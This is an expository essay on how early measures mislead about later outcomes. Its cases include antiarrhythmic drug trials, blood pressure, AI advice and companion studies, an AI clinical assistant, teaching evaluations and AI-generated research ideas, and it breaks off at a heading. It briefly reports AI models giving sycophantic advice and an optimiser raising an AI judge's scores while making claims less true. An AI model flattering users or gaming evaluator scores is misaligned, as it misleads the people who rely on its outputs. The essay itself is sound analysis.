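Heart attack survivors who have frequent premature beats, which start early in the heart's lower chambers, are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats, and it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, writes that two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had become extremely popular for suppressing even benign premature beats. The American drug regulator had approved them only for life-threatening rhythms and for milder ones that caused symptoms. Their manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other.

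The trial enrolled people who had survived a heart attack, had at least six premature beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. Doctors first looked for a drug that suppressed each patient's premature beats, checking the effect with a portable heart recorder. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), one of three drugs initially did so in 1,727 of 2,309 patients (75%). The researchers then randomly assigned only those patients to receive a drug or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which.

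So every patient who received a drug in the second stage had already shown the hoped-for early response. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The drugs multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Maloney reports that the result surprised the trial's safety board, and the researchers stopped giving both drugs. The final count, in NEJM Journal Watch (1991), was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

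Similar drugs did no better. The researchers continued testing the third drug, moricizine, in patients at higher risk, but *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that they stopped early because of extra deaths in the first two weeks. Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, describe a later trial of d-sotalol, which acts on the heart's electrical system in a different way. That trial also ended early, after 5.0% of patients on the drug and 3.1% on placebo had died. Encainide and flecainide may have caused the earlier deaths by slowing the electrical signal that makes the heart contract, which can allow the signal to circle back and set off a dangerous rhythm.

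An individual doctor had little chance of noticing the harm. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports one-year survival of 95% on placebo and 90% on the drugs. A doctor with 20 such patients would expect one death in a year without the drugs and two with them. With all 20 on the drugs, the doctor would still have a 39% chance of seeing no more than one death. Somebody would have to follow about 150 patients on each treatment for a year to identify the safer one with a 5% risk of error.

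A doctor who compared patients with each other could have become more confident in the drugs. In this trial and its successor, patients whose premature beats were easy to suppress had a rate of arrhythmic death about 40% lower than patients whose beats were hard to suppress, probably because they were at lower risk to begin with. But when the drugs were compared with placebo, they suppressed premature beats and increased deaths.

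Deaths can also make the early measurements look better, because patients who die are no longer measured. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a smaller trial of another such drug, lorcainide. By the sixth week, 9 of 48 patients on the drug had died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. Among the patients the researchers could still measure, only 2 of 24 on lorcainide had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic agent, and noted that they had not designed the study to evaluate survival.

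Conversely, a doctor who judged beta blockers, an older class of heart drug, by the heart recorder would have underrated them. Maloney notes that they improved survival after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to suppressing premature beats.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since wrongly extended the trial's findings to patients with other heart conditions, for whom there is no direct evidence of the same harm. Late outcomes are better evidence than heart recordings, but they may not hold for patients unlike those studied.

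### Blood pressure

Blood pressure has a much better record as an early measure. *Pharmacological blood pressure lowering for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular disease* (Adler, Agodoa and colleagues, 2021) pooled the records of 344,716 people from 48 randomised trials, with a median follow-up of just over four years. For every 5 mmHg by which treatment lowered systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading), the risk of a major event such as a stroke or heart attack fell by about 10%. Larger reductions brought proportionally larger benefits. The relative benefit was similar in people with and without existing cardiovascular disease.

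Among people without earlier cardiovascular disease, the comparison groups had 31.9 major events per 1,000 people per year, and the groups with more effective treatment had 25.9. About 167 people would have to take the more effective treatment for a year to prevent one event, and nobody could know which of them had avoided it.

Blood pressure also predicts some outcomes better than others. In *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012) used 18 trials to estimate that a new treatment must lower systolic pressure by at least 7.1 mmHg before one can confidently predict that it will prevent strokes. The average difference between groups in Adler and colleagues' trials was 6.3 mmHg, so the pressure readings from a single trial would often leave some doubt. Lassere and colleagues found no reduction large enough to support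 a prediction about deaths from all causes.

Doctors can act on a blood pressure reading today because earlier researchers followed patients for years and counted how many had strokes. Similarly, *Clinical trial simulation of antiviral drugs* gives HIV as an example of an infection whose clinical consequences build up slowly over many years. Researchers can use suppression of the virus in the blood as an earlier measure.

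### Ratings and outcomes of AI advice

Research on personal advice from AI models has had much less time to collect outcomes, and some of it relies entirely on ratings. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 50 posts from a Reddit forum for people seeking help with self-discipline. For each post, they collected two highly rated comments from the forum and generated replies with GPT-4o and GPT-5. They recruited 161 people who worked in fields such as teaching, counselling and human resources to judge the replies without knowing where they came from.

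Both models scored higher than the top Reddit comments for likely effectiveness, and GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the newer GPT-5. When the raters imagined the person following each piece of advice for several months and ranked the replies by long-run benefit, the models' lead over the Reddit comments grew. But nobody in the study followed any of the advice, so this ranking was only another forecast by the same raters. Reddit users had also chosen the top comments by immediate evaluation, since most voters had presumably not tried the advice.

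The ranking of the replies depended on which question raters were asked. In a second experiment, 49 raters judged replies that an AI model had edited, sometimes with guidance from the first group's comments. Human comments edited without that guidance ranked first for overall effectiveness, but GPT-4o's replies edited the same way ranked first for long-term benefit. Data on how the advice turned out might have shown which ranking to trust.

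People may also rate advice highly because its manner is pleasant. Akbulut and colleagues cite a comparison in which AI models gave more sycophantic advice than people did, that is, they were more inclined to flatter or agree with the person asking. The person may enjoy such advice and still be worse off for taking it.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a question about their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies. About 95% returned for a second survey two to three weeks later, after they had time to act on any advice.

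Of the people who had discussed a personal question, 75.6% said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had often received suggestions about their hobbies. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. People followed advice with serious or hard-to-reverse consequences about as often as trivial advice.

Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into a single well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, relative to where each had started (95% interval from 0.03 to 0.15 lower). Anyone who judged the conversations by people's mood that day would therefore have preferred the ones about hobbies. By the second survey, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, with an interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher.

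People who followed the advice reported greater improvements in well-being than people who ignored it. The same was true in the hobby group, where the improvement was at least as large. Acting on almost any suggestion may be good for people, or people who are ready to change may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. A developer who surveyed only satisfied followers would probably attribute the whole improvement to the advice.

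The trial makes it unlikely that one such conversation has a large effect on general well-being within three weeks, but it is less informative about whether the advice was good. Someone who receives sound advice about changing careers may still be filling in applications three weeks later, and may feel worse for it. The trial also cannot show how AI advice compares with a friend's advice or with none, because everyone in the study talked to an AI model. A second AI system screened out potentially harmful replies, which made up 0.09% of the total.

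### Six weeks with an app and a year with a companion

In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot talks to users about their feelings and suggests activities such as journaling or complimenting someone. They randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges either to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks or to join a waiting list.

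The students with the app reported more positive feelings, less loneliness and a stronger sense of belonging than the control group. They also avoided a decline in mindfulness that the control group reported. The effects were small. The clearest was on positive feelings, where by the sixth week a randomly chosen student with the app would score higher than one without it about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the app did nothing. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety, stress or confidence in academic work.

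When the researchers asked what using the Flourish app had been like, 58% of participants who had used it volunteered that their well-being had improved. Many of those students might have felt better anyway, so this figure sounds much more impressive than the comparison with the control group. Even the controlled result may be too favourable, because students on a waiting list know they are missing something and those with an app know what it is supposed to do. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third owns shares in it.

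Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed people for much longer. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using it.

People who used the chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them a year later, and tended to still use them intensively. Initial use had no significant direct link with later well-being after the researchers controlled for initial well-being and current use. It did have a small indirect link through later use, because people who were using the chatbots more heavily a year later had lower well-being. For intensity of use, this indirect link was about 0.03 standard deviations. Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, which the researchers think explains most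 of the connection.

Nobody assigned these people to use a chatbot, so other causes could produce the same pattern. Adjusting for initial well-being accounts for some of the differences between users, but not for what happened to them during the year. Someone whose relationship ended in the sixth month might feel worse, see fewer people and talk to a chatbot more. The researchers measured later use, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey, so they cannot tell which changed first.

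Attrition is a separate problem, because 63% of the original group did not complete the second survey. Suppose 500 of 1,000 users are heavy users and the chatbots have no effect, with half of each group doing well a year later. If only 20% of the heavy users who are doing well answer, because they are busy, while 40% of everyone else does, the researchers will hear from 150 heavy users and 200 light users. Only a third of those heavy users will be doing well, compared with half of the light users, so the study would wrongly find that heavy use was harmful. If heavy users who were doing badly were instead the least likely to answer, the study could miss a real harm. Zhang and colleagues corrected for dropout when they modelled chatbot use, but any such correction depends on assumptions about the people who didn't answer.

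The study is good evidence that heavy chatbot use often persists, and that among the people who answered, those using the chatbots most heavily a year later were doing slightly worse. It does not establish that the chatbots harmed them or that the chatbots are safe. It is a reason to be wary of treating continued use as a sign of quality, since the people most likely to keep using them were no better off.

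### AI assistance in Kenyan clinics

Medical trials can count outcomes that do not depend on the patient's opinion. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested an assistant called AI Consult at 16 clinics in Kenya in 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Clinical officers, who treat patients there but are not doctors, typed their notes as usual while GPT-4o checked them for problems and showed a green, yellow or red signal. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the assistant, enrolled 9,691 patients and followed them for 14 days.

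| Measure | Result with the AI assistant |
|---|---|
| Physicians' ratings of the recorded diagnosis | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high |
| Physicians' ratings of the treatment plan | Odds of an appropriate plan 1.71 times as high |
| Patients' satisfaction | Same median score |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2%, against 2.0% without it |

The main outcome was treatment failure, which included death and symptoms that did not clear up. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the assistant, but the number of patients in each group differed greatly at some clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the assistant and only 24 saw one without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the assistant reduced the odds of failure by 23%, with a confidence interval from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

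This leaves room for a worthwhile benefit. With about 4,700 patients in each group and a failure rate of 2%, the trial could reliably detect only a fall to about 1.3%, even if every patient's result were independent. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Another, Alastair Denniston, explains in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that would clear up anyway, so better reasoning may change few outcomes.

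The physicians may also have overestimated how much the care improved, because they were judging written notes that the assistant was prompting officers to improve. The trial found no clear difference on more specific measures, such as correct use of antibiotics and treatment of high blood pressure. In 1,000 cases with a red alert, officers followed the assistant's advice fully in 19.5% and partly in 57.3%.

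Fourteen days is long enough to see whether an infection clears up, but too short to see most of the benefit of finding diabetes or high blood pressure. NPR describes a four-month-old boy who came to one of the clinics with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought it was a cold until the assistant pointed out the boy's raised heart rate. Njeri listened to his heart and heard a sign of a defect, which a specialist confirmed. If Njeri had sent him home, the cold would probably have cleared up within two weeks, and the visit would have counted as a success on the trial's main measure.

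## Teaching: early results compared with later learning

Schools and universities collect a lot of early evidence about teaching, mostly exam marks and student ratings. This evidence is hard to check against what students can do later, because students usually choose their own courses and teachers. If a professor's former students do well in engineering, that may only mean that good engineers chose that professor. The US Air Force Academy assigns students to professors at random, which allowed two economists to compare early and later results of the same teaching.

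### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) studied the records of 10,534 students. Everyone who takes introductory calculus at the academy follows the same syllabus and sits the same exams at the same time. Each professor marks one exam question for every student in the course, so a lenient professor can't raise the marks of just one class. Students must then take further mathematics, physics and engineering, even if they plan to specialise in the humanities, so those who had a poor calculus teacher can't avoid the later courses.

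Professors affected both sets of results by similar amounts. Having a professor who was one standard deviation better at raising calculus marks improved those marks by 0.05 standard deviations, or about 0.6% of the available points. Having one who was a standard deviation better at preparing students for later courses improved results there by 0.05 standard deviations. To see whether these were the same professors, Carrell and West split each professor's later effect into two parts:

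effect on later courses = ρ × effect on calculus marks + φ

Here ρ is the share of the first effect that carries over, and φ is everything else the professor did that helped or harmed students later, such as teaching ideas that the calculus exam didn't test. The estimate of ρ is −0.14, so a professor who raised calculus marks by one point would lower later marks by about a seventh of a point. This estimate is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the covariance behind it includes every possible relationship between the two effects, from perfect positive to perfect negative correlation. If the estimate is correct, the calculus effect explains only about 2% of the variance in professors' effects on later courses, which makes calculus marks almost useless as a guide to later learning and perhaps slightly misleading.

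Even with the early measure, identifying a good professor takes a long time. Class averages in calculus vary by about 0.25 standard deviations for reasons unrelated to who is teaching. By Carrell and West's figures, professors would have to teach about 22 classes of 20 students each before real differences between them explained half the variation in their averages, but the average professor in the data had taught seven.

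### Student ratings

Carrell and West also ranked the calculus professors by their two estimated effects and by their students' ratings. Ratings correlated at 0.36 with the effect on calculus marks and at −0.31 with the effect on later courses. Even when asked how much they had learned, students gave higher ratings to professors whose students later did worse. The professor who ranked last for later results was sixth for ratings and seventh for calculus marks.

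The two effects had a rank correlation of −0.68, which is much stronger than the estimate of ρ implies. The method probably exaggerates the correlation. Some classes do well whoever teaches them, and a class that does well in calculus usually does well afterwards. These differences between classes are about three times as large as the differences between professors. When a professor's students do well at both stages, the method therefore attributes little of this to the professor, who may just have had good classes. It attributes more to the professor when students do well at only one stage. With seven classes per professor, the estimates would have a correlation of about −0.4 even if the two effects were unrelated.

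This also weakens the evidence that high ratings are a bad sign. If the estimates for the two stages tend to move in opposite directions, anything that goes with a high estimate for calculus will tend to go with a low one for later courses. In a 2008 version of the paper, Carrell and West called ratings "poor predictors" of later achievement. That is a safer conclusion than saying high ratings predict low achievement, but poor prediction is still a serious problem for universities that use ratings to decide promotions.

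### Why higher marks might lead to worse results later

Students of less experienced professors without doctorates did better in calculus but worse in the courses that followed. This finding is more secure because the 2008 version compared professors' qualifications directly with students' grades. Carrell and West suggest that teaching methods explain it. All the professors had a copy of the exam in advance. Newer professors may have kept closely to what it covered, while experienced ones may have taught the subject more broadly and given students a deeper understanding.

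Students may also have picked up study habits. A student who does well after exam coaching may overestimate their own ability and work less hard in the next course. Carrell and West also suggest that students with disappointing calculus grades may have worked harder afterwards to make up for them. In that case, the later results would make professors who taught calculus badly look better than they were, and would measure teaching no better than the early results did. The data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

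The 2008 version also covered other subjects and used several estimation methods. The table gives the effect of having a professor who is one standard deviation better, in standard deviations of students' grades.

| First course | Effect on first-course grades | Share carried over (ρ) | Total effect on later courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculus | 0.08 | −0.60 to −0.18 | 0.06 to 0.08 |
| Chemistry and physics | 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0 to 0.01 |
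| English and history | 0.21 | −0.05 to 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.04 |

Only calculus professors had a statistically significant effect on later courses. English and history professors made the largest difference to first-course grades, but hardly any of it lasted. In chemistry and physics, professors could mark their own students' exams, so some of their apparent effect on first-course grades may have been generous marking.

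### Practising mathematics with a chatbot

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024, published in a journal in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues compared early and later results over a much shorter period. Their experiment involved nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised problems and then sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

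The school assigns pupils to ordinary classes at random, and the researchers gave each class one of three ways to practise. Some classes used only their notes and textbook. Others could also use GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window. The remaining classes had a version of GPT-4 with safeguards. Its instructions included the correct solution to each problem, the mistakes pupils commonly make, and a direction to give hints without giving away the answer.

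| Way of practising | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Chatbot with safeguards | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than pupils with books, but 17% lower in the exam (95% confidence interval from 3% to 30% lower). The safeguarded version raised practice scores by 127% compared with books and avoided nearly all of the harm to exam results, but it did not improve them. A school that judged the tools by practice scores would therefore have correctly ranked the safeguarded version above the ordinary one, but it would also have ranked the ordinary one above books, which led to better exam results.

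Asking the pupils would not have corrected the mistake. Those who used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who used the safeguarded one thought they had done significantly better in the exam.

Pupils' most common message to the ordinary chatbot was "What is the answer?" When Bastani and colleagues sent GPT-4 that message ten times for each problem, it answered correctly only 51% of the time. But the chatbot did not do clearly more harm on exam problems where it had made more logical errors in practice. The researchers concluded that the main problem was pupils using the chatbot as a "crutch", rather than learning the wrong methods from its mistakes. If so, a newer model that almost always answers correctly could do as much harm, while raising practice scores even further.

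The exam took place within the same 90 minutes as the practice, so a school could detect the harm quickly just by taking the chatbot away and setting another test. The experiment cannot establish whether the pupils had caught up by the end of the year.

### Test scores and adult earnings

Test scores were a much better early measure in a study that followed children into adulthood. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II*, linked school and tax records for more than a million American children and measured teachers by *value-added*, the average gain in their pupils' test scores. Children with high value-added teachers were more likely to attend college, earned more as adults and were less likely to have children as teenagers. Replacing a teacher in the bottom 5% with an average one would increase pupils' lifetime income by about $250,000 per classroom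 in present value, or $10,000 per pupil in a class of 25.

This study lacked the academy's random assignment, which was one source of controversy over value-added. The economist Jesse Rothstein had shown that the usual calculations could attribute large effects on fourth-grade scores to fifth-grade teachers. A teacher can't change last year's scores, so stronger pupils must have been ending up with particular teachers. Carrell and West ran the same check at the academy and found no such effect. Other researchers found that adjusting for earlier scores removed the bias. Rothstein and others also disputed the later findings on adult outcomes, and Chetty and colleagues published replies.

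The earnings result is surprising because teachers' effects on test scores fade quickly. Carrell and West cite one study in which a fifth of the effect remained after a year, and another, in mathematics, in which half remained after one year and none after two. The first year's scores were a better guide to how those pupils would do as adults than a retest after two years, which might have led someone to conclude that the teaching had made no lasting difference.

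Differences in what teachers or pupils had to do to get good early results can explain why the studies' findings differ. Raising a whole class's scores over a school year usually requires teaching skills that pupils go on using, even if some teachers also coach for the test. The academy's professors had already seen the exam, so they could raise marks by concentrating on what was in it and leaving out ideas that students would need in engineering. In Turkey, the practice score measured what pupils could do with a chatbot, so they could raise it by letting the chatbot do the work.

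No experiment has held the teaching constant and changed only the early measure, so this explanation is an inference. If it is correct, tying pay to value-added could make the measure less reliable, because teachers would have more reason to coach. Carrell and West support a proposal by the economists Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal to base teachers' pay on tests made up entirely of new questions. Teachers could then not gain by coaching pupils on questions from earlier tests.

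### Fifty-two studies of AI in education

In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford published a review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*. This review and an earlier one identified 52 papers with strong evidence of cause and effect from a collection of 1,686. Students generally learned more when they used AI to understand new material than when they used it to produce their work, though neither use helped consistently.

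Rismanchian and colleagues compared written problems with graph problems, because students can paste written problems into a chatbot more easily. After ChatGPT's release, students on an American mathematics platform began spending less time on written practice problems than on graph problems. In supervised tests, their results on written problems also fell relative to graph problems. The faster practice, normally an encouraging sign, probably meant that students were skipping the thinking.

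Newer experiments have also complicated the findings from Turkey. Contractor and Reyes asked 211 American undergraduates to learn an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay on it. Those with AI knew more about the topic immediately and a week later, even without the AI. Students who mainly used it to draft the essay wrote better essays with it, but lost that advantage when they later wrote one unaided. This fits the distinction between producing work and learning, but the students chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them could explain the result.

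Withholding answers is not always better. Cao and colleagues gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5. Some received the answer and an explanation at once, while others first received encouragement and hints. The students who got immediate answers scored higher on a later test, although the others felt more encouraged and independent. Bastani and colleagues' safeguards used solutions and advice from teachers, which may be why they worked better than an ordinary chatbot. In several other studies, students enjoyed working with AI more but learned no more. For example, student teachers in Germany who analysed physics data with a chatbot thought it more effective than Excel, but their learning gains were not significantly different.

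Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether AI tools produce lasting gains in learning. Where they report that gains persisted, the follow-up tests came three days to a week later, much sooner than the later courses at the academy. Results can change even within a single course. In a large online course in Turkey, personalised AI messages modestly improved midterm results but not final exam scores. The messages also led more students to sit the final, and if those students were weaker than average, their scores could have hidden a real improvement among the rest.

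## Research and strategic decisions

People may learn at very different times whether a piece of research is correct, whether the idea works, and whether it matters. Correctness is sometimes clear at once. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a basic kind of logic puzzle grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof. But a method that is faster on enormous puzzles may be slower on the ones people need to solve, and programmers can find out only by running it. Some of the result's importance was clear immediately, because many earlier results had assumed the hypothesis and so lost their support. Nobody yet knows how much other researchers will do with the new method.

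In most research, finding out whether an idea works takes weeks or years of experiments. Supervisors, funders and AI systems have to choose between ideas before the experiments are done, usually from written descriptions.

### The same ideas before and after execution

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, measured how much opinions of an idea change after it is carried out. The ideas were for new ways of prompting language models. Expert researchers had written some of them, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had generated the rest. Reviewers had already scored the written descriptions in an earlier study.

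The researchers then randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 other experts, on a topic the expert had chosen. These experts spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. A further 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing which ideas came from AI. Another 23 people had started the work but not finished it, and only one stopped because of the idea.

| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
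|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

Effectiveness scores, which rate how well a method does against existing ones, fell by 1.88 points for the AI ideas and 0.05 for the human ideas. The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on every measure but ended up lower on all of them.

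When each idea counts once, the reversed ranking is not statistically significant. The human ideas' final lead on effectiveness could easily be chance (p = 0.27), but the difference between the two falls is very unlikely to be (p = 0.003). Si and colleagues explain that comparing an idea with its own earlier score removes the differences in quality between ideas. That would help if good ideas scored well both times, but the scores before and after were almost unrelated. For effectiveness, the correlation was 0.17 among AI ideas and 0.02 among human ones, so the subtraction removes very little noise. A simpler explanation is that the difference in falls is a much larger quantity:

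difference in falls = AI lead before + human lead after = 1.17 + 0.66 = 1.83

Judging by the p-values, the two comparisons have similar margins of error, which the 1.83-point gap exceeds but the 0.66-point gap does not. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

The human lead becomes significant on most scores if all 181 reviews count separately. But four or five reviews of the same paper all reflect the strengths and weaknesses of one project, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent reviews.

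The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Before execution, many had assumed that the method would work. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Afterwards they could see weak results, missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Some AI ideas also involved more work than anyone could do in three months. In six of them, the experts replaced the proposed human evaluators with automatic scoring, but leaving those six out did not change the conclusions. One AI idea relied on a dataset that does not exist.

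The later scores still came too early to measure importance, because the reviewers were reading new papers and could not know whether anyone would use the methods.

### Tests with newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old, and the closest newer tests differ too much in design to count as replications. The AI ideas held up better in one of them. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) asked 25 language models and 73 social scientists to predict which features of academic papers correlate with discussion of racial or gender inequality, and to propose theories explaining why. The correct answers came from an analysis of a large collection of papers.

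Raters who did not know the source preferred the models' theories, and the models' predictions were at least as good as the average scientist's. The models averaged 0.40 and the scientists 0.13 at predicting which combinations of features go with discussion of racial inequality, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models were slightly better on one of the other three tasks and about equal on two. But the raters seem to have favored elaborate theories. An AI rater, whose scores closely matched the human ones, gave higher ratings to theories with more causal steps and more words, though those theories predicted no better than simple ones.

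Reviewers in a blind comparison may also be able to guess which ideas came from an AI. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), reviewers rated AI proposals lower than research papers from 2026. They flagged 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, but also 39% of the papers. The ideas in the papers also had an advantage because researchers had already carried them out and written them up.

For some ideas, an automatic experiment can replace the reviewers. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system in which language models propose ways to train other models, write the code and run it. Within ten rounds, the system raised a small model's accuracy in mathematics from 48.0% to 69.4%, just above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course. On a second task, it cut the time needed to train a small language model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but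 the best human solution took only 2.1. Each experiment on the second task trained for only 25 minutes, so the models could learn from hundreds of results. A benchmark like this quickly shows whether an idea works on a small model, but the idea may still fail on a large one.

### Predicting which ideas will work

Experts have a poor record of predicting experimental results from descriptions. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which specialists in language technology judged which idea in each of 45 pairs, taken from published papers, had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five specialists judged each pair, and their majority verdict was right 48.9% of the time. Individuals agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected if all five had guessed at random.

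The researchers trained a version of GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 other pairs and let it search earlier papers. It chose correctly in 64.4% of the same cases. That is only seven more correct answers than the specialists gave, so the comparison is not very precise. On the full test of 1,585 pairs, it was correct 77% of the time. Without the training, GPT-4.1 did about as well as guessing.

The best models of late 2026 can predict some results without special training. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 269 proposed changes to machine-learning programs. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the change would help or harm in 82% of cases, and its predictions accounted for about half the variation in the results (R² = 0.49). If predictions and results follow a bell curve, choosing the idea a model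 ranks highest achieves √R² of the gain from the best idea, or 70% here. But the researchers had deliberately asked for harmful changes in half the cases. A team choosing among ideas that are all supposed to help probably faces a harder problem.

Language models are also used to judge research ideas without running experiments. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) compares two versions of each of 26 early research ideas: the one the original researchers carried out and an untested rewrite by an AI model. An AI judge preferred the researchers' version in 13 pairs and the rewrite in 10. In the other three, its preference changed with the order of the two versions. Researchers sometimes pursue bad ideas, so some of the 10 verdicts for the rewrite may have been right. In a separate pilot, though, the judge treated citations of earlier work as a sign that an idea was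 unoriginal and credited bolder, unchecked claims as novel.

Optimising research ideas for an AI judge's scores can make them much worse. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) had models propose claims about how a neural network's design affects its performance. Other researchers had already tested the combinations these claims covered, so Yang and Shi could look up whether each claim was true. They then let an AI optimiser adjust the instructions and workflow for generating claims to raise an AI judge's scores for novelty and quality. The scores rose, but the share of claims that were true fell by 46% to 68%, depending on the model and the type of network. The optimiser produced only one such workflow, so another attempt might have done less damage.

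Human reviewers also have difficulty judging research ideas from descriptions. Li and Chen note that in the study that supplied Si and colleagues' ideas, experts agreed on only 56.1% of rankings, where chance would give 50%. Agreement on complete papers at two large AI conferences was 66.0% and 71.9%. Reviewers of complete papers can see the results, which probably explains some of the difference.

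### Recognition after decades

Researchers usually measure importance by whether other people take up the work. Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, gave an AI system only the literature available up to a certain date, then looked for its ideas in papers from the next 30 months and scored the matches by citations and where they were published. Ideas that an AI judge had rated more novel tended to score lower (correlation −0.29). *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) used keywords instead. AI-generated ideas contained 28.5% of the keywords at the following year's research frontier, compared with 36.5% for human papers that built on the same earlier work.

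Both measures use what researchers did next as the standard for what they should have done. An idea that nobody took up scores badly whether it was worthless or ahead of its time, and 30 months may be too short to tell which.

Specialists in citation data call a paper that goes unnoticed for years and then suddenly attracts attention a *Sleeping Beauty*. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for them among 22 million papers. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its best year, year m. If ℓₜ is the height of the line in year t and cₜ is the actual number of citations, the paper's score is

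B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), summed from t = 0 to m

A paper whose citations rise steadily scores zero. A paper that gets no citations until its tenth year, when it gets 20, scores 90. If those 20 citations come in its fiftieth year instead, it scores 490.

The scores form a continuous range, with no clear gap between Sleeping Beauties and ordinary papers. Many of the highest-scoring papers became influential more than 50 years after publication. They include Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper on a paradox in quantum mechanics, and a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson that went largely unnoticed for over a century. Readers of the top papers often came from a different discipline. Experts in the original field might therefore have understood such a paper and still been unable to foresee its use, just as the reviewer of the heartbeat function could not know what the next programmer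 would need.

Few papers, however, are recognized late. Ke and colleagues estimate that nearly 90% of papers have already passed their peak in citations and dropped sharply. Van Raan (2015) reports in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* that the chance of a deeply neglected paper ever being recognized falls rapidly the longer it is neglected. A university that judges papers by their early citations will therefore be right about most of them, but it may miss some of the most important.

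Some late recognition may be luck. *A mathematical theory of citing* describes a simulation of scientists who choose their references at random. One simulated paper gets little attention for ten years and then becomes widely cited, although no paper is better than any other. Ke and colleagues tested two other simple models of chance, and neither produced cases as extreme as the real ones. When they randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, the highest score for delayed recognition was 30, while one real physics paper scored 1,722. Chance may still explain many mild cases. There is no way to count the papers that deserved attention and never got it.

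### How well grant reviewers predict impact

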